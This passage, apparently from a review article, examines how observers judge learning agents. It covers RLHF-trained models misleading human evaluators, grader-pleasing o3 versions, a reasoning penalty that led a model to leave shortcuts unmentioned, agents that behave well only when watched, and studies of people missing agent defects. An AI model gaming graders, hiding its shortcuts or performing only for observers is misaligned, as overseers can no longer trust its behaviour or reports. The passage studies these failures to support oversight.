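| Reading, imitating judges of this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, imitating users who compared chatbots | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely improved. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't getting lazy. If people approve 80% of correct programs, a figure assumed for illustration, they were 2.7 times as likely to approve a correct program as a wrong one before training, but only 1.7 times as likely after it, which makes their approval weaker evidence that a program is correct.

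Later work has questioned the explanation for this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it cut the passages off so early that in about 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The network that scored the answers never received the passage. A model trained under these conditions can learn to sound right but not to be right. The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier work had also lacked the full text. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help in checking the arguments.

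They then reran one of the two reading set-ups with a newer model, the full passages and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, the opposite of the original result. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as the score rose. The cuts therefore explain much of the model's failure to improve, but perhaps not all of the original pattern.

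Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems too. They accept that training on feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but their findings undermine the claim that ordinary RLHF produced the effect. The evidence about the evaluators is stronger, because people did approve more of the trained models' wrong answers, whatever had gone wrong in training.

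When Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original set-up, their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. An observer couldn't detect this from a single answer, however carefully they checked the argument for it, but would probably spot it at once by comparing twenty answers in a row.

### From human judges to automatic graders

When an automated grader scores a model's answers, the model can learn to satisfy the grader in the same way. The o3 versions that kept or broke a promise depending on what they believed about their grader came from such a training run. Højmark and colleagues also gave them 14 coding evaluations. In these, the invented documents described a grader whose preferences conflicted with those of users or developers on harmless matters of style, such as whether to use double quotes. On average, later versions followed the grader's preferences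 more than earlier ones, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

When the researchers tried documents in which the disagreement didn't involve the grader, the versions' preferences stayed flat or changed comparatively little over training. This suggests that later versions weren't simply absorbing invented documents more readily. In a separate test, the researchers compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted the ordinary model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating version's by 86.

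The o3 results come from versions without safety training, so we can't use them to estimate how often a released model would behave this way. But they are fairly direct evidence that training on a grader's verdicts can move a model towards pleasing the grader, a change that a person watching its ordinary behaviour couldn't see.

Adding levels with a moved coin fixed the CoinRun agent, but the same approach may fail here. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly anticipates its grader earns a high score, so training does not push it to change. When the grader is wrong, training favours a model that pleases the grader.

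Unlike the robot hand, a model that seeks reward in their sense has to represent its grader and act on its beliefs about the grader. Their definition of a grader includes a monitor that checks the model after release. A model that behaves well to satisfy a monitor may have no reason to behave well without one, so this kind of approval-seeking can lead a model to act differently when watched.

Penalising the visible signs of a problem can also hide it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and not part of any production model. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the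 reasoning, while features of the solutions that tend to go with cheating became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader no longer saw the reasoning, talk of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the agent to leave shortcuts unmentioned.

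This finding is about what the model wrote, which someone who only watches its actions never sees. It doesn't show that those actions became harder to interpret. For such an observer, training would be worrying if it put the same pressure on the actions she relies on, as happened with the robot hand.

### A belief that stops falling

Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that an agent has a wrong objective. She assumes that an agent with the intended objective behaves well in 95% of episodes, and one with a wrong objective in 30%. Each good episode then multiplies the odds of a wrong objective by 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32. After five good episodes in a row, she puts the chance of a wrong objective at about 0.03%.

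Now suppose she thinks one in five agents with a wrong objective would behave as well as a good agent whenever someone is watching. Good episodes let her quickly rule out the other four-fifths, but they don't help her tell the remaining fifth from good agents.

| Good episodes in a row | Belief in a wrong objective if no agent performs for observers | If 1 in 100 misaligned agents does | If 1 in 5 does |
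|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.4% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.15% | 2.2% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 0.11% | 2.2% |
| 100 | under 0.001% | 0.11% | 2.2% |

If p is the prior probability of a wrong objective and q is the share of misaligned agents that perform for observers, the belief can't fall below:

p·q / (1 − p + p·q)

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, this is 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%. Watching for another year won't lower it. In CoinRun, the observer could hope to see a level with a moved coin. Here, even when the two objectives call for different actions, the agent will always choose the right action because she is watching.

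An agent trained on approval might look better than one with the intended objective, because even a good agent sometimes makes mistakes that look bad. Suppose agents trained on approval behave well in 99% of watched episodes and agents with the intended objective do so in 95%. Each good episode is then slight evidence that the agent was trained on approval. After 50 flawless episodes, the observer's belief that the agent has the wrong objective has climbed back from about 2% to 15%.

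An observer should be wary of using this result, though, because it depends on knowing that good agents behave well 95% of the time and not 99%. Small errors in that estimate add up over 50 episodes. If the true rate for good agents is also 99%, the flawless record is no reason for suspicion.

### Observers who don't take help for granted

People don't treat every teacher as equally helpful. Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues, in *Not by number alone*, model how someone judges a teacher from what he chooses to show:

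P(demonstrations | what the teacher knows, α) ∝ exp(α·U − C)

U is how useful the demonstrations are to the learner, C is how many there are, and α is how much the teacher cares about being useful. At α = 0 the teacher is indifferent and tends to show as little as possible. Here the observer infers α using Bayes' rule, whereas in standard Bayesian teaching the learner assumes the teacher is helpful.

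The researchers tested the model on 1,024 people, each of whom saw a cartoon about a gadget with four functions. A teacher discovered some or all of the functions and demonstrated some or all of those he knew. People who saw him demonstrate two functions rated him lower if he had known all four than if he had known only those two. When he had known all four, they also rated him lower for showing the less valuable pair. The model, which had two adjustable parameters, accounted for 96% of the variation in average ratings across 15 conditions.

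An observer can treat an agent in the same way. In the blue-tile example, she might think the agent is equally likely to be trying to inform her or to be choosing at random between equally good routes. If it then takes the white route, her belief that it has learned to avoid blue rises from 0.50 to 0.73, between the literal observer's 0.67 and the pedagogical observer's 0.80. Her belief that it was trying to inform her falls only from 0.50 to 0.45. Considering both possibilities protects her from the worst overconfidence, but she learns little from one trip about which kind of agent she is watching.

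Participants in the gadget study could blame the teacher for an omission because the cartoon had shown them what he knew. They could have judged a developer the same way if they had known that the developer had seen a thousand episodes and posted three. But an observer of a trained agent usually doesn't know what the agent has learned, so she can't tell what it is leaving out.

*Epistemic trust* (Shafto, Eaves and colleagues, 2012) models how young children deal with a related uncertainty when deciding whom to believe. The child uses a person's past claims to infer whether that person knows the answer and whether they mean to help. A wrong claim could come from ignorance or bad intentions, and each leads the child to expect something different from the next claim. This requires past claims that the child can check. An observer of an agent would similarly need to have seen it in situations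 that distinguish the right objective from a wrong one, and these are often scarce.

In *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (2023), Oey, Schachner and Vul go further and model deliberate deception. The liar works out which lies the listener would believe, and the listener works out whether and how this speaker would lie. In their experiments, how extreme people's lies were and which statements they doubted depended on what was likely in the world and what each side stood to gain. For example, a report of an enormous catch should arouse more suspicion if the fisherman is paid by the kilo than if he has nothing to gain. To reason this way about an agent, an observer needs some idea of what a dishonest agent would want, but what the agent wants is what she is trying to find out.

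Suspicion can also make an observer learn less from an honest agent. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon et al., 2023) simulates a buyer whose purchases reveal its tastes to a seller, who can use them to set prices. When the buyer reasoned about the seller, its purchases revealed less about its tastes. Sellers that reasoned about this learned to reinterpret the purchases or disregard them. A seller that disregards every purchase is hard to fool, but it learns nothing about an honest buyer. These were computer agents playing a simple game, so the result illustrates a possibility and doesn't measure how people behave.

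### The price of suspicion

Suppose an observer has to approve or reject 1,000 agents after watching each for five episodes. As in the earlier example, 900 have the intended objective, 80 have a wrong one and show it, and 20 have a wrong one but behave as well as the good agents when watched.

About 712 agents will have a perfect record, and roughly 16 of them will have a wrong objective, nearly all of them performers. An observer who has never considered performers will approve all 712 and feel almost certain about each. A suspicious observer knows that about 2.2% of the 712 are bad, but she can't tell which, because they all have perfect records. If she rejects all 712, she turns away about 44 good agents for every bad one. That makes sense only if approving a bad agent does more than 44 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, which might be true of a system that controls a power station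 but surely isn't true of a robot vacuum cleaner.

She could also become stricter about mistakes. If she rejects every agent that has even one bad episode, she catches about 84 of the 100 agents with wrong objectives. But she also rejects about 204 good agents, because one in twenty of a good agent's episodes is bad, so seven in ten of her rejections are wrong. If she waits for a second bad episode, she still catches about 78 of the bad agents and rejects only about 20 good ones.

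Neither rule works well against the 20 agents that perform for observers. The strict rule catches four or five of them, but only because they slip up as often as good agents do, and the lenient rule usually catches none. A suspicious observer has a more accurate idea of how wrong she could be and a good reason to stop collecting records of the same kind, but she still can't tell a good agent's perfect record from a performing agent's.

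### Is a literal reading good enough for present agents?

One could object that this is too pessimistic because most current agents don't strategise about who is watching. A character in a platform game doesn't. For such agents, Milli and Dragan's proof supports reading behaviour literally, provided the observer's model of how they act is correct. On this view, the observer should look for situations where different objectives would lead to different behaviour, and worry less about deception.

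There is evidence for this even among advanced language models. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Agents also often misbehave in plain view of testers instead of behaving well to impress them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses 25 scenarios to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rate was 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

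Cheating doesn't have to be strategic either. *Why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek v4 Pro, tentatively links cheating to a general tendency to bluff, for example by answering confidently about a software tool that doesn't exist. It acknowledges that cheating and bluffing may share some other cause.

The low rates are harder to interpret. A rate of 0.8% could come from an agent that has learned not to cheat, or from one that avoids cheating when it suspects a test. The tracker counts cheating and doesn't measure intent. Some models do take inspection into account. Apollo Research has published reasoning in which a model told not to use code considered using it anyway, noted that inspectors would be able to see, and decided to comply, so its visible behaviour matched its instructions.

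The reply is also weaker for agents trained on approval, which can mislead a literal observer without planning to. For example, the robot hand's behaviour fitted "grasp the object" perfectly from the evaluators' viewpoint. A literal observer can allow for this by adding "do whatever looks right to the judges" to her list of possible goals. This makes her less certain, which is an improvement, but she still needs to see something the judges missed to tell that goal from the intended one.

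How far the observer can rely on literal inference therefore depends on the agent. For a maze or platform-game agent that gets no information about its audience, the share of performers, q, is nearly zero, so enough good behaviour in distinguishing situations can lower her belief in a wrong objective as far as she likes. For a language model that sometimes reasons about inspectors, q could be large enough to matter. She can't estimate q by watching, because performers behave just like good agents whenever she is there.

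## How well do people judge learning agents from video?

Inverse planning and Bayesian teaching predict what a viewer should conclude from an agent's behaviour. To find out what people actually conclude, several research groups have shown them recordings of agents and asked them questions. Many of these agents play Atari games from around 1980 and are far simpler than the AI systems of 2026, but the results are still relevant because the experiments test how people judge what they see, which hasn't changed much.

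Most of the viewers had an easier job than someone checking a trained agent for an unknown fault, because they knew what the agent was supposed to do, that one of two agents was flawed, or the few goals an agent might have.

### What viewers say about a robot that is learning

Hilpert and colleagues started by interviewing nine people, five of whom had some background in reinforcement learning. The participants watched a simulated character learn to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. They imagined that they were going to teach it and said aloud what they thought was going on. The researchers collected 264 statements and found four common themes.

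| Theme | Mentions | Typical remark, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 23 | It wants to explore, or to get across as quickly as it can |
| Knowledge | 36 | It has memorised which squares to avoid |
| Decision making | 50 | It is just trying out moves, or it is following a system |
| Learning mechanisms | 18 | It tried a move and realised that this wasn't a mistake |

Viewers talked about how the agent chose its moves about twice as often as about its goals. Remarks about the agent sending signals were too rare to form a theme. This weakly suggests that people don't watch a machine as if it were trying to teach them, though a character on a grid has few ways to signal anything.

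Some interviewees thought the agent was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although nothing in its reward concerned safety. An agent rewarded only for reaching the exit also learns to avoid holes, because falling into one stops it from getting there. But if a risky shortcut became worth taking, the agent would take it, which would surprise viewers who thought it was cautious.

For the larger study, the researchers recruited 35 people online and later excluded one for inattentive answers. Each person watched three clips of each of two simulated robots, from early, midway and late in its training. A cleaning robot had to clear up two patches of dirt and leave a room without breaking the furniture, and a robot arm had to push a box of medication across a table to where a patient could reach it. After every clip, participants estimated how much of the task the robot had learned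 and wrote an answer on each of the four themes. The remaining 34 people wrote 816 answers in total.

People estimated the robots' progress well. Their estimates rose from clip to clip for both robots. Early on, they thought the cleaning robot was learning faster, and later they thought the arm was, which matched the rewards the two robots were earning. In the written answers, remarks that a robot lacked knowledge, or that its goal was to learn about its surroundings, had almost disappeared by the last clips.

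When people described a robot's goals, they mostly mentioned completing the task, doing it well or finding out about the surroundings, and a few said it had no goal. "Doing it well" included speed, accuracy and safety. One participant thought the arm wanted to place the medication safely for the patient, even after reading what the robot was rewarded for. It received points for bringing the box closer to the target and a large bonus for delivering it, but nothing for safety.

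The study can't show how often people detect a wrong objective, because neither robot was learning one and the researchers had told participants the right objectives and rewards before they watched. Someone who has just read that a robot should clean up dirt will naturally write that its goal is to clean up dirt.

Even if people track an agent's progress accurately, they may not notice that it is learning the wrong objective. Someone watching CoinRun's ordinary levels would correctly report that the agent was getting better at the game, even though it was learning to run to the right rather than to get the coin.

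### How viewers misread learning

*Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) reexamines the 816 answers, along with 204 answers about how participants would teach the robots, and identifies three recurring misunderstandings.

Many viewers mistook exploration for a failure to learn. One wrote that the robot was "not learning here at all", and another that it seemed to decide at random. The second viewer may well have been right, because a robot that hasn't yet found any reward has no basis for choosing one move over another and can act almost at random early on. But it can still be learning from what happens.

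Viewers also overlooked gradual gains. One thought the robot had learned something and then forgotten it, because it made another error on its third attempt. Another dismissed a success as an accident.

Part of the problem is that this kind of learning can take a long time to show in the robot's behavior. The cleaning robot's algorithm revises its estimate of a move's value using the reward that follows and the estimated value of the next position. If the exit is 14 moves away and is the only source of reward, the robot's first visit raises only the estimate for its last move. On the second visit, the estimate for the move before that starts to rise. If the robot takes the same direct route every time, the estimate for its opening move won't rise until the 14th visit. When the researchers simulated a version of the cleaning task, the robot's estimates changed a great deal during the first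 2,400 steps, before its rewards visibly rose. They propose showing viewers a signal of these hidden changes, called Insight, which they have so far tested only in simulation.

The remaining misunderstanding was about how the robot prioritizes its goals. One viewer was sure that avoiding furniture was a primary goal and thought the robot got stuck whenever furniture was in the way. The researchers interpret such remarks as a sign that viewers underestimate how well the robot can learn to balance its subgoals.

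The paper gives examples of each misreading but doesn't report how many people made it. If the misreadings are common, they suggest that people used to thinking "it hasn't learned yet" would explain the odd behavior of an agent learning a wrong objective in the same way. Sometimes they would be right to wait, as with the simulated mouse that headed for the corner before it learned to go to the cheese. But they would also wait for an agent that had already settled on a wrong objective.

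### Which of two agents is flawed?

Picking out the flawed agent from a pair should be easier than noticing a problem unprompted. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) tried the paired task with Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall.

The researchers trained two agents to copy the moves of an expert program. For one agent, they added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that showed the expert's most likely next move. The other agent saw random pixels there, so it had to learn from the game itself. Both played at least as well as a human baseline. The first agent played well by relying on the hints, and would presumably have played badly without them.

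The researchers showed videos of both agents to 31 students and asked which had the more robust strategy. Fifteen (48.4%) chose the agent that relied on hints, 11 (35.5%) chose the sound one and five couldn't tell. If the 26 students who chose an agent had guessed at random, they would have split at least this unevenly more than half the time. The researchers also couldn't tell the two agents apart by watching them.

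The students then saw the same videos with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's decisions. The researchers made the maps by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time and measuring how much the agent's output changed. This time 18 students chose the sound agent and eight the flawed one, and 21 of the 31 said that the flawed agent mainly used the hint pixels. Students clearly learned something from the maps, but the evidence that the maps improved their choice between agents is weaker, because coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time, and the students were watching the videos for a second time.

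*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar test with Space Invaders, a game in which the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen, shelters behind barriers and shoots at descending aliens. One agent saw the whole screen. The researchers hid the area containing the ship from the other agent, which scored almost as well after much longer training.

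Sixty people played the game for five minutes and then watched each agent play a full game. The researchers told them that one agent had a faulty sensor and asked them to say which one, and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers.

In the two groups of 30, 57% and 63% picked the flawed agent, and nobody correctly named the flaw. Both groups then studied 20 screenshots with explanations, but each group got a different kind. For one group, a neural network redrew each screenshot with a small change that would have made the agent act differently. The network never moved the ship when it redrew the flawed agent's screenshots, which was a strong clue that the ship's position didn't affect that agent's decisions. For each screenshot, the other group saw the most similar real screenshot in which the agent had acted differently. Even with 25 million screenshots to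 choose from, some matches were poor, with aliens appearing or disappearing for no obvious reason.

| Game and what viewers had seen | Chose correctly | Chose wrongly | Couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, video | 35.5% | 48.4% | 16.1% |
| Breakout, video with saliency maps | 58.1% | 25.8% | 16.1% |
| Space Invaders, group A, video | 57% | 33% | 10% |
| Space Invaders, group A, after redrawn screenshots | 90% | 7% | 3% |
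| Space Invaders, group B, video | 63% | 30% | 7% |
| Space Invaders, group B, after similar real screenshots | 47% | 30% | 23% |

After seeing the redrawn screenshots, 60% of group A also named the flaw, compared with 17% of group B. Group B's drop from 63% to 47% was not statistically significant, and the number who chose the wrong agent stayed at nine. The poor explanations seem to have done more to make people unsure than to mislead them.

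When the video results from the two groups are combined, 36 of the 55 people who made a choice were right. Random guessing would produce a split at least this uneven only about 3% of the time, so viewers may have noticed something about the flawed agent's play. But they judged it from a single recorded game and may have noticed only a quirk of that game.

None of the 36 people who chose correctly said the flaw involved the ship. About nine would have done so if they had guessed at random among the four possible flaws, which suggests that people had ruled it out. That was sensible, since an agent that dodges bullets looks as if it knows where its ship is. One participant reasonably but wrongly suspected that the agent couldn't see the barriers, because they had more damage on the side facing the ship.

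### Flaws that show and flaws that don't

Near-chance choices are what Bayes' rule predicts in these experiments, because the likelihood ratio stays close to 1 when two agents behave almost identically.

Olson and colleagues picked these flaws because they were hard to see, after trying others that people spotted easily. An agent that couldn't see half the screen played only in the other half, and one that couldn't see the bullets spent most of the game under the barriers. The figures of 57% and 63% therefore apply to a flaw chosen for being hard to spot, and can't be used to estimate what share of flaws people would miss in general.

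Similar flaws can arise without anyone planting them. In Pong, two players bat a ball back and forth, and the computer opponent always follows the ball. According to *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), an agent can therefore learn to position its paddle by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The two strategies look the same as long as the opponent keeps following the ball.

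Greydanus and colleagues misread their own Pong agent. It beat the computer opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. When they watched it play, they thought the agent was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. Saliency maps showed that the agent paid little attention to the ball while setting up the shot, and they concluded that it had learned a precise series of moves that worked against this predictable opponent. Later work has questioned how faithfully such maps reflect an agent's reasoning, so this conclusion may not be right either. But their first interpretation shows how readily experts, too, see a clever plan in successful behaviour.

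An agent can also have strange expectations that never affect what it does. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, showed 124 people an agent playing a simple strategy game. 14 times during the game, people predicted which of four objects the agent would attack next, and then saw what it did. Some people also saw saliency maps, some saw bars showing how many points of each kind the agent expected, some saw both, and some saw neither.

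The agent expected heavy penalties for harming its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy. It had formed its estimates while exploring, when it sometimes attacked friendly units at random, and the estimates still included that risk after exploration stopped. Only eight people noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars. The agent never seemed to attack a friendly unit unless it had no alternative, so people couldn't have noticed the problem from its actions alone. Most people who saw the bars also missed it. If about half the participants had them, roughly one in eight of those noticed the problem.

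At one of the 14 points where participants predicted the agent's action, it could attack either a tank that threatened a friendly unit or an enemy elsewhere. It attacked the enemy elsewhere, and 77% of participants had predicted wrongly. Many had expected it to attack the tank because the tank was weak or because it endangered friendly units. The agent's priorities led to a different action than the priorities people attributed to it, so this choice gave them a chance to correct their view. Yet no group's predictions became more accurate over the 14 points. A few surprises evidently weren't enough for people to learn what this agent valued, although some points were much harder than others, which could have hidden a modest improvement.

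### Can viewers name a wrong goal?

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could identify an agent's goal, rather than a blind spot or a reliance on hints. The researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue and lets the player eat them for a while. One agent earned reward for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for staying alive. The fourth lost reward for every moment it survived, so its goal was to die as quickly as possible.

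The researchers gave 100 people these four goals and asked which one an agent was pursuing. They tested four kinds of explanation. One, which is close to simply watching, was a video of what the agent had done from a similar position during training. People who saw the video were right 53.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The other explanations covered only the agent's next action or the rewards it expected, and people scored between 22.5% and 34.9% with them.

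People can get some information about an agent's goal from watching it, even when the goal is peculiar. But of roughly 100 answers about videos of the agent that was trying to die, only 45 were right. Another 28 said it was after energy pills and ghosts, and 21 said it was trying to survive. The confusion with ghost hunting makes sense, because an agent trying to die and an agent hunting ghosts both have reasons to run towards ghosts. The survival answers are harder to explain, unless people thought the agent was bad at the game. That wouldn't have been unreasonable, because the agents did sometimes make moves that were poor for their own goals.

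Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to attribute sensible goals to agents. Their evidence comes from an explanation that described only the agent's next move, so people had to rely largely on their expectations. They chose "survive" 144 times out of 400 and "lose a life" 86 times. But with no preference they would have chosen each goal about 100 times, and they chose eating pills and ghosts, which is also a sensible goal, only 59 times. These results show some bias towards survival and eating dots, but not much reluctance to suspect an agent of wanting to die, at least when that goal is one of the options.

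The task was manageable largely because of the list. A person checking a trained agent has no such list and has to think of "it wants to die" herself. People might do better with more footage, but the study didn't test this because no group watched whole games without an explanation.

More footage helps only if it shows the agent choosing between its possible goals. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) describes agents trained with rewards of different sizes for several things. Participants judged which of two things an agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent, so guessing would be right a third of the time. One simulated driver earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Among people who saw only videos, 18% got this comparison right when the clips were a random sample,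 and 26% when an algorithm had picked out important moments.

For a Pac-Man agent that valued blue ghosts slightly more than ordinary pills, the equivalent figures were 12% and 30%. The 12% is clearly worse than guessing. One likely reason is that the maze is full of pills, so even an agent that prefers ghosts spends most of its time eating pills. A viewer who judges by what the agent does most often will get its priorities wrong.

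The algorithm picked moments where the agent estimated that its best action was worth much more than the next best. Showing people these moments significantly improved their answers across all the Pac-Man agents, which fits the prediction that the choice of situations matters more than the length of the video. In the motorway game, where the agents had less scope to behave differently, it made no significant difference overall. Viewers couldn't pick out these moments in the same way on their own, because the algorithm used the agent's internal estimates to find them. In both games, people who saw those estimates as bars next to still pictures did better than people who saw only videos.

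Even when people work out an agent's objective, they may not see how it affects the agent's performance. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) showed people five still images of each of three Pac-Man agents, along with the agent's move in each image. People then tried to pick the one or two objects that mattered most to each agent. Those who saw nothing else averaged 0.8 correct agents out of three, compared with about 0.3 for choosing one or two of the six objects at random. Those who also saw redrawn images like the ones in the Space Invaders study averaged 1.65. But they were no better at choosing which agent should play for them if they wanted a high score or a long game. Huber and colleagues suggest that people often assume an agent that survives longer will score more, although a reckless one can score more by chasing blue ghosts.

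### Do viewers know when they can't tell?

An ideal observer who sees two agents behave identically, and has no other reason to suspect either, should stay at 50% and say that she can't tell. In the Breakout and Space Invaders experiments, at most 16% of people who had seen only the videos said they couldn't tell. The rest may have been overconfident, or they may have known they were guessing, since there was no penalty for guessing.

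Confidence ratings give a better test. With the Ms. Pac-Man videos, people said they were confident or very confident in 271 of their 400 answers, but only about 57% of those answers were right about the agent's goal. Confidence was still somewhat informative, since people were right in only 31% of the answers they were unconfident about.

People who see only behaviour also don't seem to feel that anything is missing. Huber and colleagues asked participants to rate their satisfaction with the information they had. Those who saw only the agents' moves rated it 3.77 out of 5. Another group, who also saw redrawn images from an older and less reliable method, rated theirs 3.20, even though they identified slightly more of the agents' priorities.

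## Do people catch the errors of present-day software agents?

A person can watch a whole game of Space Invaders in a few minutes, but an AI agent that writes software or uses a web browser produces far more to review. It may open dozens of pages, run commands and change files, and the record of its actions, called a trace, can run to tens of thousands of words.

The result also tends to look finished. When a game character runs past a coin, the coin is still visible on the screen, but a program with a wrong rule prints its answer as neatly as a correct program does. The person checking the work may also know less about it than the agent does, which is often why they delegated it.

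Several recent experiments have tested whether people catch the errors of software agents. Most of the faults in these experiments were mistakes, not wrong objectives, and participants could usually run the agent's code, look things up or ask it questions as well as watch it. If people with those advantages miss a fault, someone who only watches will probably miss it too.

### Code that passes its checks

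In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew some Python to build six small functions with a coding agent. The agent wrote its code directly into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent about it. Each function had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it, and the researchers had told them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

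The researchers controlled whether the agent's code was correct. In each round of three tasks, one solution was correct, one failed the checks and had a comment pointing out the problem, and one had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The order varied from person to person, and after the first round people saw how their three solutions had done.

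People fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix it (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Success rates varied widely between tasks, but confidence stayed about the same.

| What the silent defect did | Fixed | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
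| Dropped people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Kept a machine's first status reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Kept the first waiting-list request in the file, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

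The researchers also traced where each of the 43 failed attempts went wrong. In six, people relied on the automatic checks alone. In 23, they did something generic, such as rerunning the task's example or telling the agent to check its work. In five, they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't the actual one. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't recognise what it meant, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

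On the supplied example, the program that ignores refunds gives the same output as a correct one, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as it is when watching CoinRun with the coin at the wall. To expose the defect, someone has to enter a charge and an equal refund and check whether the total is zero. People produced a test that exposed the defect in 35 of the 71 tasks, and recognised the defect in 30 of those. In the other 36 tasks, they fixed only two defects. So they were fairly good at recognising a defect once a test exposed it, and most of the difficulty was in producing such a test. A person who can only watch can't run tests and has to wait until the agent happens to do something that exposes the defect.

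Results improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. About 92% of people went beyond the automatic checks in each round, but they recognised more of the defects in the second. Some said that seeing their first results had made them suspect a trap. People's confidence predicted their success no better in the second round than in the first.

Suspicion may also fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. One correct result is weak evidence that the next will be correct, so it should barely reduce suspicion. But the 11 attempts came from only six people, and across the whole study people fixed about 40% of silent defects both before and after the visible failure. Dissanayake and colleagues call the pattern suggestive, which seems right.

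People had some sense of how carefully they had checked. Sixteen of them fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher, out of five, on the task where they succeeded. They also spent longer on successful tasks, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 on unsuccessful ones. An employer deciding whether to rely on someone's approval would learn more by asking how carefully she had checked than by asking how sure she was.

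### When the process looks reasonable

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. The agent shows its plan, a description of each action and a series of screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people set the agent three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Adding a pizza to an online cart went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, and listing a website's tuna appetisers went wrong in five of ten. The hardest task, working out what a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, went wrong in 10 of 12. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. One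 participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway. Another believed the agent's log, which said it had added three items to the cart, although the cart on the screen held two.

The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants read a summary, with the full trace available, and judged whether the agent's answer was right.

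| Type of summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Short text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Each type of summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the gap between the types. People's explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and one wrote that its steps "seem logical".

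Inverse planning may explain why this misleads people. Sensible steps are good evidence of what an agent is trying to do but weak evidence that it succeeded, because an agent looking for a ticket price takes much the same steps whether or not it finds the right one. They are also weak evidence of which of several similar goals the agent has. An agent that had learned to produce answers that look complete might follow the same plan and visit the same pages.

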